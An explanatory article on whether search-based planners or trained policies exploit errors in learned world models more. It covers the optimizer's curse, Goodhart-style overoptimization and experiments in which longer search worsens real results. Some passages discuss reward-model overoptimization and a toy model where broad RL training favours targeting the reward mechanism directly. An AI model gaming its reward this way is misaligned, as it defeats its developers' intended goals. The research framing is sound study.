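# Do trained policies exploit errors in learned models less than planners that search at every decision?

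## How planners and trained policies use a learned model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. The total reward it collects over an episode is its return. A model-based agent also trains a neural network, called the learned model or world model, on past experience to predict what will follow an action and often how much reward will come with it. The agent can then try out behavior in the model, where a collision does no damage, before acting in the world.

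The agent can use the model when it makes a decision or beforehand, during training. A decision-time planner searches the model for a good course of action whenever the agent has to choose. An amortized policy, or actor, is a separate network that is trained inside the model beforehand and then maps each situation directly to an action. The word "amortized" comes from accounting, and here it means that a large amount of computation during training lets every later decision take little computation.

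Planners and trained policies are both optimized against a model's predictions, some of which are wrong. Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, calls a planner "an adversarial consumer of its own model", because searching for high predicted return tends to find actions whose predicted return is mistakenly high. A trained policy is also optimized for predicted return, but over a long training run that covers many situations at once. It is less clear whether the policy ends up relying on the model's errors as much as a planner does.

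### Two rooms and a door

A small simulated task called Wall illustrates the difference. A wall with one narrow door divides two rooms, and the agent has to get from a starting point to a target. In *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026), the agent receives one image of its start and one of its target, and each action is a small displacement along two axes. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) adds the rules that make the task hard: the start and target are on opposite sides of the wall, and a move that hits the wall stops there unless it passes through the door.

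A model of this task is trained on 1,920 recorded trajectories of 50 steps each. *DINO-WM* (2024) introduced the model that several later studies test on this task. A pre-trained image network turns each picture into numerical features. The learned part takes the current features and the next five moves, and predicts the features five steps later. The model has no built-in rule that walls are solid. It learned how walls affect movement from the recordings, so its accuracy at the edge of the doorway depends on how many recorded moves went there. The range of states and actions that the recordings cover is the model's support, and a prediction outside it is extrapolation. Errors are likely at the door. In *DINO-WM*'s tests on layouts absent from the training data, the rival models struggled to find the door and get through it.

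The planner scores a plan by comparing the features the model predicts for the end of the plan with the features of the target image. The distance between them is the predicted cost, which the planner tries to minimize. Other models predict rewards, which the planner adds up into a predicted return and tries to maximize.

### Searching at every decision

The most common search procedure in this research is the cross-entropy method (CEM). In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) run the released planner on Wall as follows.

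1. Sample 300 action sequences at random. Each sequence contains 25 two-dimensional moves, so it is a list of 50 numbers, and the planner draws each number from its own bell curve.
2. Roll every sequence out in the model, which takes five predictions per sequence because the model advances five moves at a time.
3. Rank the sequences by predicted cost.
4. Keep the best 30 and refit the bell curves to them, so that the next draw centers on their average and spreads about as widely as they do.
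5. Repeat until 30 rounds are complete, then return the average of the final distribution as the plan.

In the first round, most sequences stay in the starting room. A few happen to move toward the door, the model predicts that they end nearer the target, and the next round samples more sequences like them. By the last round, the samples differ little from one another. The search scores 9,000 sequences in total, and *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) reports that one plan with the same settings takes 45,000 model predictions.

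The agent usually executes only the first part of such a plan, then observes its state and searches again. This is called replanning, or model-predictive control. *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) describes the strict version, in which the agent executes one action and discards the rest of the sequence. Each new search starts from an observed state, which keeps prediction errors from accumulating along the path, as *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* (2018) explains. Many evaluations replan less often. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the agent carries out a whole plan before observing its state again, for at most three rounds. On Wall and a second navigation task, the released planner had failed 179 of 600 episodes after one round and 33 after three. However, replanning does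 not change the model, so if the model wrongly predicts a passage beside the door, the next search can pick the same passage again.

### Practicing in imagination

The best-known agents that use a learned model to train a policy belong to the Dreamer family. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) train three networks together: a world model, an actor that chooses actions, and a critic that estimates the future return from a given state. Each imagined rollout starts from a state in the agent's recorded experience. The actor picks an action, the model predicts the next state and the reward, and they repeat this for 16 steps. The critic estimates the return after those steps. Training then makes an action more probable if the imagined return that followed it exceeded the critic's estimate, and less probable if it fell short. A small bonus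 keeps the actor's choices varied. The critic learns to match the returns of the imagined rollouts.

An actor trained this way on Wall, with a reward for nearing the target, would start from many points on both sides of the wall during training. It would have to learn one general tendency to head for the door, because it could not plan a new path for each pair of start and target.

When Dreamer acts in the world, it encodes the latest observation, updates its internal state and samples an action from the actor, "without lookahead planning". It still uses the model to summarize the situation for the actor, but not to predict what would happen next. The CEM planner on Wall makes 45,000 such predictions before its first move.

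The actor's forward predictions happen during training rather than at each decision. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which presents the previous version of Dreamer, reports running 2,500 imagined trajectories in parallel on a single graphics processor. At 16 steps each, that would be 40,000 predictions, close to the count for one CEM plan, and the process repeats throughout training.

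### What counts as exploitation

Suppose the model of Wall wrongly predicts that an agent clipping the door frame slides through. This error becomes model exploitation when an optimizer compares thousands of paths and chooses one that clips the frame because the model overrates it. Bista (2026) draws the same distinction in *Reinforcement Learning*, noting that an error in ordinary prediction is often just an error, whereas a policy optimized for predicted return can steer toward situations where the model is wrong.

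*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the vocabulary back to the 1990s and finds that the set phrase took hold only after two papers of 2018 and 2019. It also offers a formal definition. Write $J(\pi)$ for the real return of a policy $\pi$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ for the return the model predicts. The model is exploitable if some pair of policies satisfies

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi),$$

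so that the model reverses which of the two is better. A graded version requires both differences to exceed a threshold $\varepsilon$, which leaves trivial reversals out. The strict version turns out to be nearly unavoidable. If the set of policies is rich enough that one can adjust a policy slightly in any direction and stay inside it, then a model either orders all policies exactly as the world does or reverses at least one pair. The only exceptions are cases in which every policy earns the same return. This describes a weakness in the model, though, and an optimizer may never come near the pair in question. A comparison of planners with actors has to ask which of them reaches such pairs, and how much it loses there.

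How much a model's errors harm a planner's decisions depends on more than their size. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) built a grid world with a wall, a single door and a key, in which only six of the twelve numbers describing the state affect the right decision. They added noise to the irrelevant numbers in one model and mainly to the relevant ones in another, until the models' total prediction errors were within 1% of each other. The same planner then reached the goal 97% of the time with the first model and 37% with the second. A large error can also be harmless if all candidate plans share it, because it then changes no choice, as Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Search or Scoring?*.

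Planners can also fail because the search never tried a good plan, which can look like exploitation from outside. To separate the two, Jia and colleagues take a plan that is known to work and score it with the planner's own cost. If its cost is lower than that of every plan the search tried, the search missed it, but if a tried plan has a lower cost, the model's scoring is at fault. On Wall, they scripted a path through the door, which succeeded on all 64 tasks. In 19 of CEM's 25 failures, the scripted path had a lower predicted cost than the best candidate in CEM's final round, so it would have ranked first had it been among those candidates. The researchers note that classifying a failure as a missed plan does not guarantee that a longer search would succeed, or that the model ranks the remaining candidates correctly.

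The distinction matters when reading other work because papers define the terms differently. Yin and colleagues count as "search error" any failure that some other planner could avoid with the same model, cost and budget. This includes cases where the search missed a better plan and cases where it found a plan that the model overrated. A high rate of search error in their sense could therefore include a lot of exploitation.

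Finally, the objective may be poor even where the predictions are right. For example, an objective based on straight-line distance would reward an agent for pressing against a wall with the target on the other side. Jia and colleagues check for this by applying the planner's objective to the image the simulator actually produces. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the objective separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94 when applied to real outcomes (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). It scored 0.54 when applied to the model's predictions of those outcomes, which suggests the problem there was the predictions rather than the objective.

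### Two measures that can disagree

The simplest measure of exploitation is the prediction gap: the return the model predicts for the chosen behavior minus the return that behavior obtains, or $\hat J(b) - J(b)$ for a behavior $b$. The other is the exploitation loss, the real return lost because further optimization against the model moved the choice to worse behavior. If $b_k$ is the choice after $k$ rounds of optimization, the loss at round $k$ is

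$$\max_{j \le k} J(b_j) - J(b_k),$$

the best real return at any round so far minus the present one.

Invented numbers for the door task, with returns on a scale of 0 to 100, show how the two come apart.

| Search rounds | Predicted return | Real return | Prediction gap | Exploitation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 70 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 85 | 66 | 19 | 0 |
| 30 | 95 | 40 | 55 | 26 |

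Through the tenth round of search, the gap nearly quadruples while the agent's performance keeps improving. The search is finding paths that are good, though the model overrates them, so stopping earlier would only hurt performance. Between the tenth and thirtieth rounds, the search replaces a working path with one that clips the door frame, and performance drops.

Now suppose an actor trained in the same model ends with a predicted return of 60 and a real return of 50, after reaching a real return of 58 earlier in training. Its gap is 10 and its loss is 8, while the planner at ten rounds has a gap of 19 and no loss. The planner exploits the model more if we measure by the gap, and the actor does if we measure by the loss. The planner also reaches the target more often. A claim about whether planners or actors exploit a model more means little without specifying the measure.

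A plan's predicted return can exceed its actual return even when the planner isn't exploiting errors in the model. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares the predicted and actual returns of executed plans for several planners, including one that uses gradients and so might have been expected to find the model's flaws faster. At the shortest planning horizon, every planner's predictions were 2.05 to 2.19 too high, which the paper attributes to a value estimate fitted toward the upper end of outcomes. With a shared offset like this, only the differences between planners are evidence about the optimizers, and here those differences were small.

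When Tian and colleagues executed CEM's plan after every round on Wall, the success rate fell from 0.56 at the best round to 0.39 at the last, a loss of 17 points. Counted problem by problem, the loss is 43 points, because 64 of the 148 problems had a working plan at some round and a failing one at the end. This larger figure assumes perfect hindsight about when to stop on each problem. Both figures require executing the intermediate plans, which is easy in a simulator, but a deployed agent has only the predicted values in the table.

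### What a fair comparison holds equal

A planner and a trained policy should be compared using the same model, objective, horizon, data and total computation, but few comparisons match all five.

A comparison should first hold the model fixed, because a success rate depends on both the model and the optimizer. On the Wall task, Yin and colleagues removed 11 of the *DINO-WM* model's 13 failures by changing only how the planner samples its actions; replacing the predictor with a newer one removed 2. A published planner and a published actor that use different models can therefore perform differently for reasons unrelated to search or training. *Beyond Action Prediction* includes a cleaner test, which replaces a system's trained action network with CEM and keeps the encoder, forward model and plan length the same. The model's weights should also stay frozen while the actor trains. Dreamer's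 actor ordinarily learns while its model is still changing, so it trains on a series of models with somewhat different errors, while a planner tested afterward uses only the last one.

It is hard to give a planner and a trained policy the same objective. The planner on Wall minimizes a distance at the end of its plan. A Dreamer actor maximizes predicted rewards plus the estimate of a critic, which is another learned network with its own errors. If an actor's behavior is overrated, the critic's errors may be the cause, and a planner without a critic would not be exposed to them.

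Small model errors compound over longer horizons. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a bound on how large a reversal the model can produce when rewards are between 0 and 1, and this bound grows with the square of the effective horizon. If $\delta$ is the largest error in the model's transition probabilities, the bound is about $100\delta$ when the agent looks about 10 steps ahead and $10{,}000\delta$ at 100 steps. Actual reversals may be much smaller, but for a given $\delta$ the bound is smaller for a planner that looks 10 steps ahead than for an actor that imagines 16 steps and whose critic estimates rewards far beyond them.

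The training data determine which situations the model covers, and they also supply the starting situations for an actor's practice in the model. If each agent gathers its own data as it learns, their models can diverge, and the agents are then no longer compared on the same model errors. For example, a planner that walks into the door frame adds the collision to its data, and its next model may no longer contain the error that led to it.

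Computation is the hardest item to match because the two methods use it at different times. As Bista notes, a planner uses it at each decision and a Dreamer-style agent uses it in training. The amount also varies widely within CEM, which *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* runs with 320 sequences per plan and with 9,000. To equate a planner with an actor, one has to fix the number of decisions over which to spread the training computation. An actor trained with 450 million model predictions has used as many as 10,000 CEM plans of 45,000 each. Over 100 decisions, the actor has therefore used far more predictions than the planner would, but over a million it has used far fewer. Even when the totals are equal, the optimization pressure on any single situation is very unequal, because the planner uses all 45,000 predictions of each plan on the current situation.

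## What theory predicts about search and generalization

When a planner picks the highest-scoring of many plans, the winner's score is usually too high, even if the model is right on average about every plan. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Some estimates are too high by chance and others too low, and an option with an inflated estimate is more likely to rank first, so the recommended option tends to turn out worse than estimated.

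In the simplest case, three options are all worth zero. The analyst's estimates are unbiased, and their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, because the highest estimate then often belongs to the best option. The original paper overstated how fast it shrinks, and Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced the figures. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (the paper had 0.22), and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07, and the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time.

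Disappointment in this sense is the same as the prediction gap. A planner that scores thousands of plans has the same problem as the analyst with three options, and a short derivation shows how fast the problem grows with the number of options.

### How much a search overrates its choice

Suppose a planner scores $N$ plans, and the model's prediction for plan $i$ is off by an error $\varepsilon_i$. The errors are Gaussian (they follow a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The prediction gap is the error of whichever plan wins, which cannot exceed the largest error on the list. For any positive number $t$,

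$$e^{t\,\mathbb E[\max_i \varepsilon_i]} \;\le\; \mathbb E\big[e^{t\max_i \varepsilon_i}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb E\big[e^{t\varepsilon_i}\big] \;=\; N e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The first inequality holds because the exponential curve bends upward, so the average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. The second holds because the largest term is one of the terms in the sum, and all of them are positive. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives a bound of $\ln N/t + t\sigma^2/2$, which is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\ln N}/\sigma$. The result is

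$$\mathbb E[\text{prediction gap}] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

For 1,000 plans the bound is 3.72σ. If all the plans are equally good and their errors are independent, the actual figure is about 3.24σ, so the bound is fairly tight in the worst case. The bound also grows slowly with the number of plans. To double it, a planner would have to go from scoring 1,000 plans to scoring $10^{12}$.

The CEM planner on Wall scores 9,000 plans, for which the formula gives 4.27σ. That figure is only a rough guide because the derivation assumes the planner fixes its list of plans before scoring any of them, whereas CEM samples each round of plans from around the best ones in the previous round. If similar plans have similar errors, as they probably do in a neural network, the search can find a larger error than it would in a list drawn at random.

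### One policy for many states

An actor has to learn a single policy that it will use in many different states. Suppose training selects the best of $M$ possible policies according to their average predicted return over $S$ states. If a policy's errors in different states are independent, they partly cancel, and the error in the average has a standard deviation of only $\sigma/\sqrt S$. Repeating the derivation with $M$ candidates and this smaller error gives

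$$\mathbb E[\text{average prediction gap}] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{S}}.$$

With a million policies and 1,000 states, the bound on overrating is 0.17σ. Training chooses from a thousand times as many candidates as the planner does, but its bound is less than a twentieth of the planner's. A lucky error in one state hardly matters because it is averaged with the errors in 999 other states.

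But errors in a learned model are unlikely to be independent. If the model of Wall predicts that an agent clipping the door frame slides through, it may predict this from any starting point, in which case it overrates a policy that clips the frame wherever the agent starts. If a fraction $\rho$ of the error variance is common to all states in this way, the variance of a policy's average error becomes $\sigma^2\left(\rho + (1-\rho)/S\right)$, and the actor's bound rises quickly with $\rho$.

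| Share of error variance common to all states | Actor's bound (a million policies, 1,000 states) | Planner's bound (1,000 plans) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.17σ | 3.72σ |
| 1% | 0.55σ | 3.72σ |
| 10% | 1.67σ | 3.72σ |
| 25% | 2.63σ | 3.72σ |
| 50% | 3.72σ | 3.72σ |

Even a 1% share more than triples the bound. At 25%, practicing in more states barely lowers the bound, which would still be 2.63σ with infinitely many states. At 50%, the actor's bound reaches the planner's. It can go no higher if both choose among the same 1,000 plans in each state, because a policy's average overrating cannot exceed the average of the largest errors available.

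### Where an actor's protection comes from

The calculation assumed only a million policies. If the actor could pick any of the 1,000 plans in each of the 1,000 states, there would be $M = N^S = 1{,}000^{1{,}000}$ policies, or $10^{3000}$. Then $\ln M = S\ln N$, the number of states cancels, and the actor's bound becomes $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, the same as the planner's.

This equality doesn't depend on Gaussian errors. If a policy can treat each state separately, it gets the highest average predicted return by taking the top-scoring plan in every state, as an exhaustive planner does. So an unrestricted actor trained to the optimum exploits the same errors as an exhaustive planner with the same model, objective and horizon. Any protection an actor has must come from its network's limited capacity, the limited set of states it trained on, or training that stopped short of the optimum.

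The amount of protection that limited capacity gives in practice is uncertain. A small actor network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. If we use that number for $M$, the actor's bound drops below that of the 1,000-plan planner only when the average covers more than about 3.2 million states. Gradient-based training presumably reaches far fewer policies than the parameter count allows, and the network tends to choose similar actions in neighboring states. But the effective value of $M$ is unknown, so the actor's bound could be anywhere from negligible to as large as the planner's.

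The bounds also allow an actor to have a larger gap than a planner on a particular task, because the plan with the highest predicted return need not have the largest error. Suppose the planner finds a clean path through the door with a predicted return of 95 and a real return of 94. An actor whose limited network never learned that path might clip the frame instead, with a predicted return of 90 and a real return of 10.

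Restricting the choice of policies can still help when the model is poor. Jiang, Kulesza, Singh and Lewis (2015) proved a result of this kind in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They restricted the choice through the planning horizon, since an agent that heavily discounts distant rewards has fewer policies that could be optimal. Their bound on the loss in real return is the sum of two terms, one for ignoring distant rewards and one for relying on an estimated model. A longer horizon reduces the first term but enlarges the set of candidate policies, and the second term grows with the logarithm of that set's size. More data reduces the second term. With little data, an agent can therefore do better by planning over a shorter horizon than the one on which it will be judged, much as a simple curve can predict better than a complex one when there are few data points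 to fit.

A planner can shorten its horizon, as an actor can. It can also limit its search budget or draw its candidates only from familiar behavior. These restrictions reduce overrating in either kind of agent. An actor is also restricted to some extent automatically, because one network has to choose actions in every state.

### When more search does harm

The optimizer's curse concerns the prediction gap, and a growing gap doesn't by itself make further search harmful. Suppose that the plans' true returns follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, and that the model adds independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. A plan with predicted return $u$ then has an expected real return of

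$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,u.$$

If both standard deviations are 1, the real return is on average half the predicted return. The best of 10 plans has an average predicted return of 2.18 and an average real return of 1.09. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29. Both the real return and the gap between predicted and real return more than double. The expected exploitation loss is zero at every search budget.

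Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates. In this example the adjustment halves every score, which makes the winner's predicted return correct on average. The ranking stays the same, so the planner picks the same plan and performs no better. An adjustment changes the choice only if some predictions are less reliable than others. A designer who knows that the model is inaccurate near the door frame can discount those scores more heavily, and a path through the middle of the door may then score highest.

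Search becomes harmful if very large errors are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out conditions for this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They studied reward models, which are networks trained to score a language model's answers as people would, but their mathematics applies to any score $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. They represent optimization by selecting at random among all options that score above a threshold, and then raising the threshold.

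The outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. If the error is independent of the true value and its tail thins as fast as a Gaussian's, the average true value of the selected options rises without limit as the threshold rises, provided the true value has no upper limit. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above $x$ falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $x$. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value eventually falls back to that of an option picked at random.

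An option can score very high because of an extreme error alone, or because it has a high true value and some error in its favor. If errors are Gaussian, extreme errors are so rare that the highest scores usually reflect a good deal of both true value and error. If errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score most likely comes from a single extreme error, so it carries almost no information about the true value. On Wall, for example, a model with heavy-tailed errors might usually be off by a few pixels and occasionally by the width of a room. A short search with this model would find better paths than chance, but a long enough search would mostly return paths with room-sized errors.

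In this setup, if error is independent of true value, a better option is always at least as likely to clear the threshold as a worse one, so the selected options cannot be worse on average than random ones. Further optimization can therefore at most undo the gains from earlier optimization.

Errors that depend on the true value can do damage even if they aren't heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values follow a standard normal distribution. The score is exact for options more than one standard deviation above or below the average, and has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. The error is unbiased at every true value, but as the score required for selection rises, the average true value of the selected options goes to zero. Working through the example at a few thresholds gives the following averages.

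| Lowest score accepted | Average true value of accepted options |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.32 |

Selecting harder for high scores improves results up to a point and then makes them worse. Among options that score above 4, mediocre ones whose scores are inflated by error outnumber excellent ones by more than 500 to 1. A learned world model could plausibly have errors like these. If the recordings it was trained on mostly show competent behavior, its predictions will be accurate for good plans and noisy for plans unlike those in the recordings, and a thorough search will find some of these unfamiliar plans whose scores are too high.

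These results do not distinguish planners from trained policies. Kwa and colleagues also analyze a policy trained to maximize the score minus a penalty for its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a base policy. KL divergence measures how much two policies differ in the probabilities they give to the same actions. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value is unbounded, the best policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and almost no divergence from the base policy, yet are no better than it. Such a policy copies the base policy nearly all the time and rarely produces an output with an enormous score. The theorem shows that these policies exist, but whether training finds them depends on the training dynamics. Kwa and colleagues think the score and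 the divergence would more likely both keep growing.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of a real reward model, Starling 7B-alpha. Its scores for 16,000 outputs of a chat model were roughly normal, and a guided search for token sequences with unusually high scores found little to exploit. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would gain about 0.026 in average score, at a divergence of 13.35 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information). Selecting high-scoring ordinary outputs would gain far more for the same divergence. These results suggest that the reward model has light tails. In earlier experiments, however, true quality declined under continued optimization against small reward models. Independent, light-tailed errors cannot explain that decline, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true quality.

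If rewards are bounded and the horizon is limited, a world model's predicted returns are bounded too, so their errors cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. The errors can still behave like heavy-tailed ones over the range that a search reaches. A planner that tries more plans per state will also reach more extreme errors than an actor whose network averages over many states.

### The case that trained policies are safer

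*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post by Beren Millidge for the AI safety company Conjecture, makes a broader argument in favor of trained policies. Millidge calls planners that search at every decision direct optimizers. He calls trained policies, and other networks that learn their answers in advance, amortized optimizers.

Millidge argues that planners and trained networks respond differently to more computation. With enough computation, a planner can arrive at behavior that has nothing in common with what it did before, because it is limited mainly by the size of the tree it can search. A trained network generalizes from solutions it has already learned, so its behavior in a new situation is likely to stay close to them. It uses more computation to match the distribution of those solutions more exactly. If that distribution gives little probability to unsafe behavior,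 better training makes the agent safer, and the main remaining danger is that it generalizes wrongly. Millidge also expects trained networks to show steadily diminishing returns to data and computation, which would make sudden jumps in ability less likely. Millidge concludes that such agents are "likely much safer overall", but expects advanced systems to combine both methods and is highly uncertain about their eventual form.

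The bounds above partly support this. An actor that must stay close to a limited set of behaviors will not exploit errors that raise predicted return in only one or two states, whereas a planner runs a new search in each state and can find them.

But the argument assumes that the solutions in the training data really are solutions. An actor trained inside a learned model gets its feedback from that model. If the model wrongly predicts that clipping the door frame works, clipping it counts as a success in training, and an actor that fits its training signal more closely will clip the frame more reliably. Millidge's examples of amortized reinforcement learning are model-free methods, which learn from rewards from the real environment. A Dreamer-style actor also acts without planning, but it learns from rewards that the learned model predicts.

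One commenter on the post pointed out that in reinforcement learning, extra computation mostly goes into gathering more experience rather than fitting a fixed dataset better. With unlimited experience, the data would contain everything a planner could have found, except what exploration never reached, and the trained agent would learn it too. Removing the unwanted solutions from the data could then be as difficult as removing them from a planner's search. As in the case of $M = N^S$, the protection disappears as the actor gains the freedom and experience to choose actions the model rates highly in every state.

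Another commenter objected that almost any learning problem can be described as modeling a distribution, so fitting that description cannot make an agent safe. If trained policies stay close to past behavior, that is because of how present networks happen to generalize, which could change. A further comment expressed doubt about the prediction that behavior in unfamiliar situations will be orderly. Scaling laws describe how error falls on data like the training data, not how quickly it falls on other data, and a situation can be unfamiliar in endless ways.

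A trained network might also search internally, which would expose it to model errors as a planner is, even though it wouldn't look like one. In a postscript, Millidge considers this difficult for current networks because a single pass through one has a fixed length and no branching. Commenters thought this too confident. They argued that nobody knows what architecture a search needs, and that a language model already has a kind of loop because it reads its own output as it writes. Developers can also build an explicit search around a trained network.

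A commenter in the discussion suggested a comparison that researchers can test directly, between a language model trained against a reward model and one that generates many answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest. The commenter noted that published measurements of overoptimization follow different formulas in the two cases.

### Varied training and errors that work everywhere

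Millidge treats the breadth of a policy's training as a source of caution. Recent work on reinforcement learning gives a reason to expect the opposite for some kinds of behavior. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the pressures that make some of a model's traits more common during training.

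An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, links one such pressure to the variety of the training. In the model, training in more environments can favor a strategy that works across all of them, such as reasoning about how the reward is assigned and aiming for that directly. In each environment, the agent uses a general strategy with probability $p$ and otherwise relies on skills specific to that environment. If the general strategy earns $a$ on average and the local skills earn $b$, the expected reward is

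$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b.$$

The slope of this expression with respect to $p$ is $a-b$, so training makes the general strategy more common as long as it earns more reward than the local skills. Progress is slow at first if $p$ starts near zero, because the agent seldom tries the strategy and training has few chances to reinforce it. Meanwhile, the local skills improve, which raises $b$. If $b$ catches up with $a$ early enough, the general strategy never becomes common.

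Training in more environments can favor the general strategy over local skills. If using the general strategy in one environment makes the agent more likely to use it in the others, practice in every environment reinforces it, whereas a local skill that doesn't transfer improves only through practice in its own environment. Above some critical number of environments, the general strategy becomes dominant. That number is larger if the strategy was rarer to begin with. Simulations with up to 10,000 varied environments showed the same pattern, but they assumed that the general strategy has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills.

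The model greatly simplifies by sorting every episode into one of two kinds and assuming that improving the local skills does not improve the general strategy. Generality also isn't a defect in itself. As a commenter on the post points out, arithmetic transfers very well between tasks and involves no reward-seeking.

Neither work is about errors in world models, but the reasoning carries over if the same error raises the predicted return in many situations. Suppose an actor is trained on 100 layouts of Wall. In each layout, the model predicts a false opening at a different place in the wall, and using it adds 20 points to the predicted return there and nothing elsewhere. The model also predicts in every layout that the agent can clip the door frame, which adds 5 points. An actor trained on a single layout would get the highest predicted return by learning to use the false opening. If it trains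 on all 100 and can learn only one rule, it would do better to learn to clip the frame, because that adds 5 points in every layout, while aiming for any particular false opening adds an average of 0.2.

A planner facing the same model would take the false opening in each layout, so its prediction gap would be larger than the actor's. Without these openings, it would clip the frame, as the actor does. The actor is better protected against errors scattered across individual layouts, and wider training strengthens that protection. It has no such advantage against an error that recurs in every layout, and wider training gives it more occasions to learn to use that error.

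## Experiments that give a planner more search

Whether a longer search helps or harms depends on how a model's errors are distributed, which is hard to know in advance. Researchers can test this by freezing a model, letting a planner search it for longer and executing the resulting plans. Tian and colleagues did this with the released versions of three world models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM, all of which predict image features rather than pixels. After every round of search, they executed the current plan in the simulator from the starting state and compared its predicted cost with its true cost, which is the planner's objective applied to the image that the simulator reached.

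On Wall, CEM's success rate fell from 0.56 to 0.39 over a full search of 30 rounds, with the peak after round 11. Extending the search to 60 rounds lowered success to 0.28. The median true cost began to rise after round 11, while the predicted cost kept falling. The declines over 30 rounds were smaller on Cube, where a robot arm has to move a cube (0.68 to 0.64), and on TwoRoom, another navigation task with a door (0.80 to 0.77).

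Tian and colleagues also looked at the individual problems that were solved after at least one round, and calculated the share that the final plan failed to solve. They did this for 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Some of the planners used model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which weights the sampled sequences by their scores, whereas CEM keeps only the best few. The additional tasks were Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block into a target pose), PointMaze (navigating a maze) and Reacher (moving a jointed arm).

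| Task | Planner and model | Share lost | Solved problems that the final plan failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
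| Push-T | CEM with LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| Push-T | CEM with JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| Push-T | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

Seven combinations of search method, model and task lost 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The seven include both search methods and all three models. The task seems to matter at least as much as the model, since CEM with DINO-WM lost half of its solved problems on Wall and none on Push-T or PointMaze.

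The researchers could compare a failing plan with an earlier one that had worked on 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems. In every case, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost. That alone is weak evidence of exploitation, because further search tends to lower the predicted cost whether or not the plan improves. The rising true cost on Wall is better evidence.

A planner can also search more by considering more candidates in each round. When the number of candidate sequences per round increased from 300 to 900, the final success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.45 on Wall but fell from 0.64 to 0.59 on Cube and from 0.77 to 0.76 on TwoRoom. Tian and colleagues found no significant gain on any of these tasks from tripling the candidates or doubling the rounds.

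### Why the plans got worse

Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from the same round on Wall to see what CEM was selecting for. In round 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their true costs. In round 20, only 44% did. By then the planner was choosing mostly on the model's errors, probably because the remaining candidates were so similar that their true costs differed little.

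Ranking errors in early rounds can also worsen the final plan, because CEM uses each ranking to decide where to sample next. Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst (2026), in *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM*, isolated this effect on two simulated walking and running tasks. They gave two copies of a search the same 256 starting candidates. One copy refitted its distribution to the 32 candidates that the model ranked best, and the other to the 32 that did best when executed in the simulator. Both then ran three more rounds using only the model's rankings. Correcting that single ranking made the final plan perform better in the simulator in all 12 combinations of task and training seed. The models were weak, and in a related audit they ordered pairs of candidates little better than chance. A planner in use could not make this correction, because it would have to execute every candidate first.

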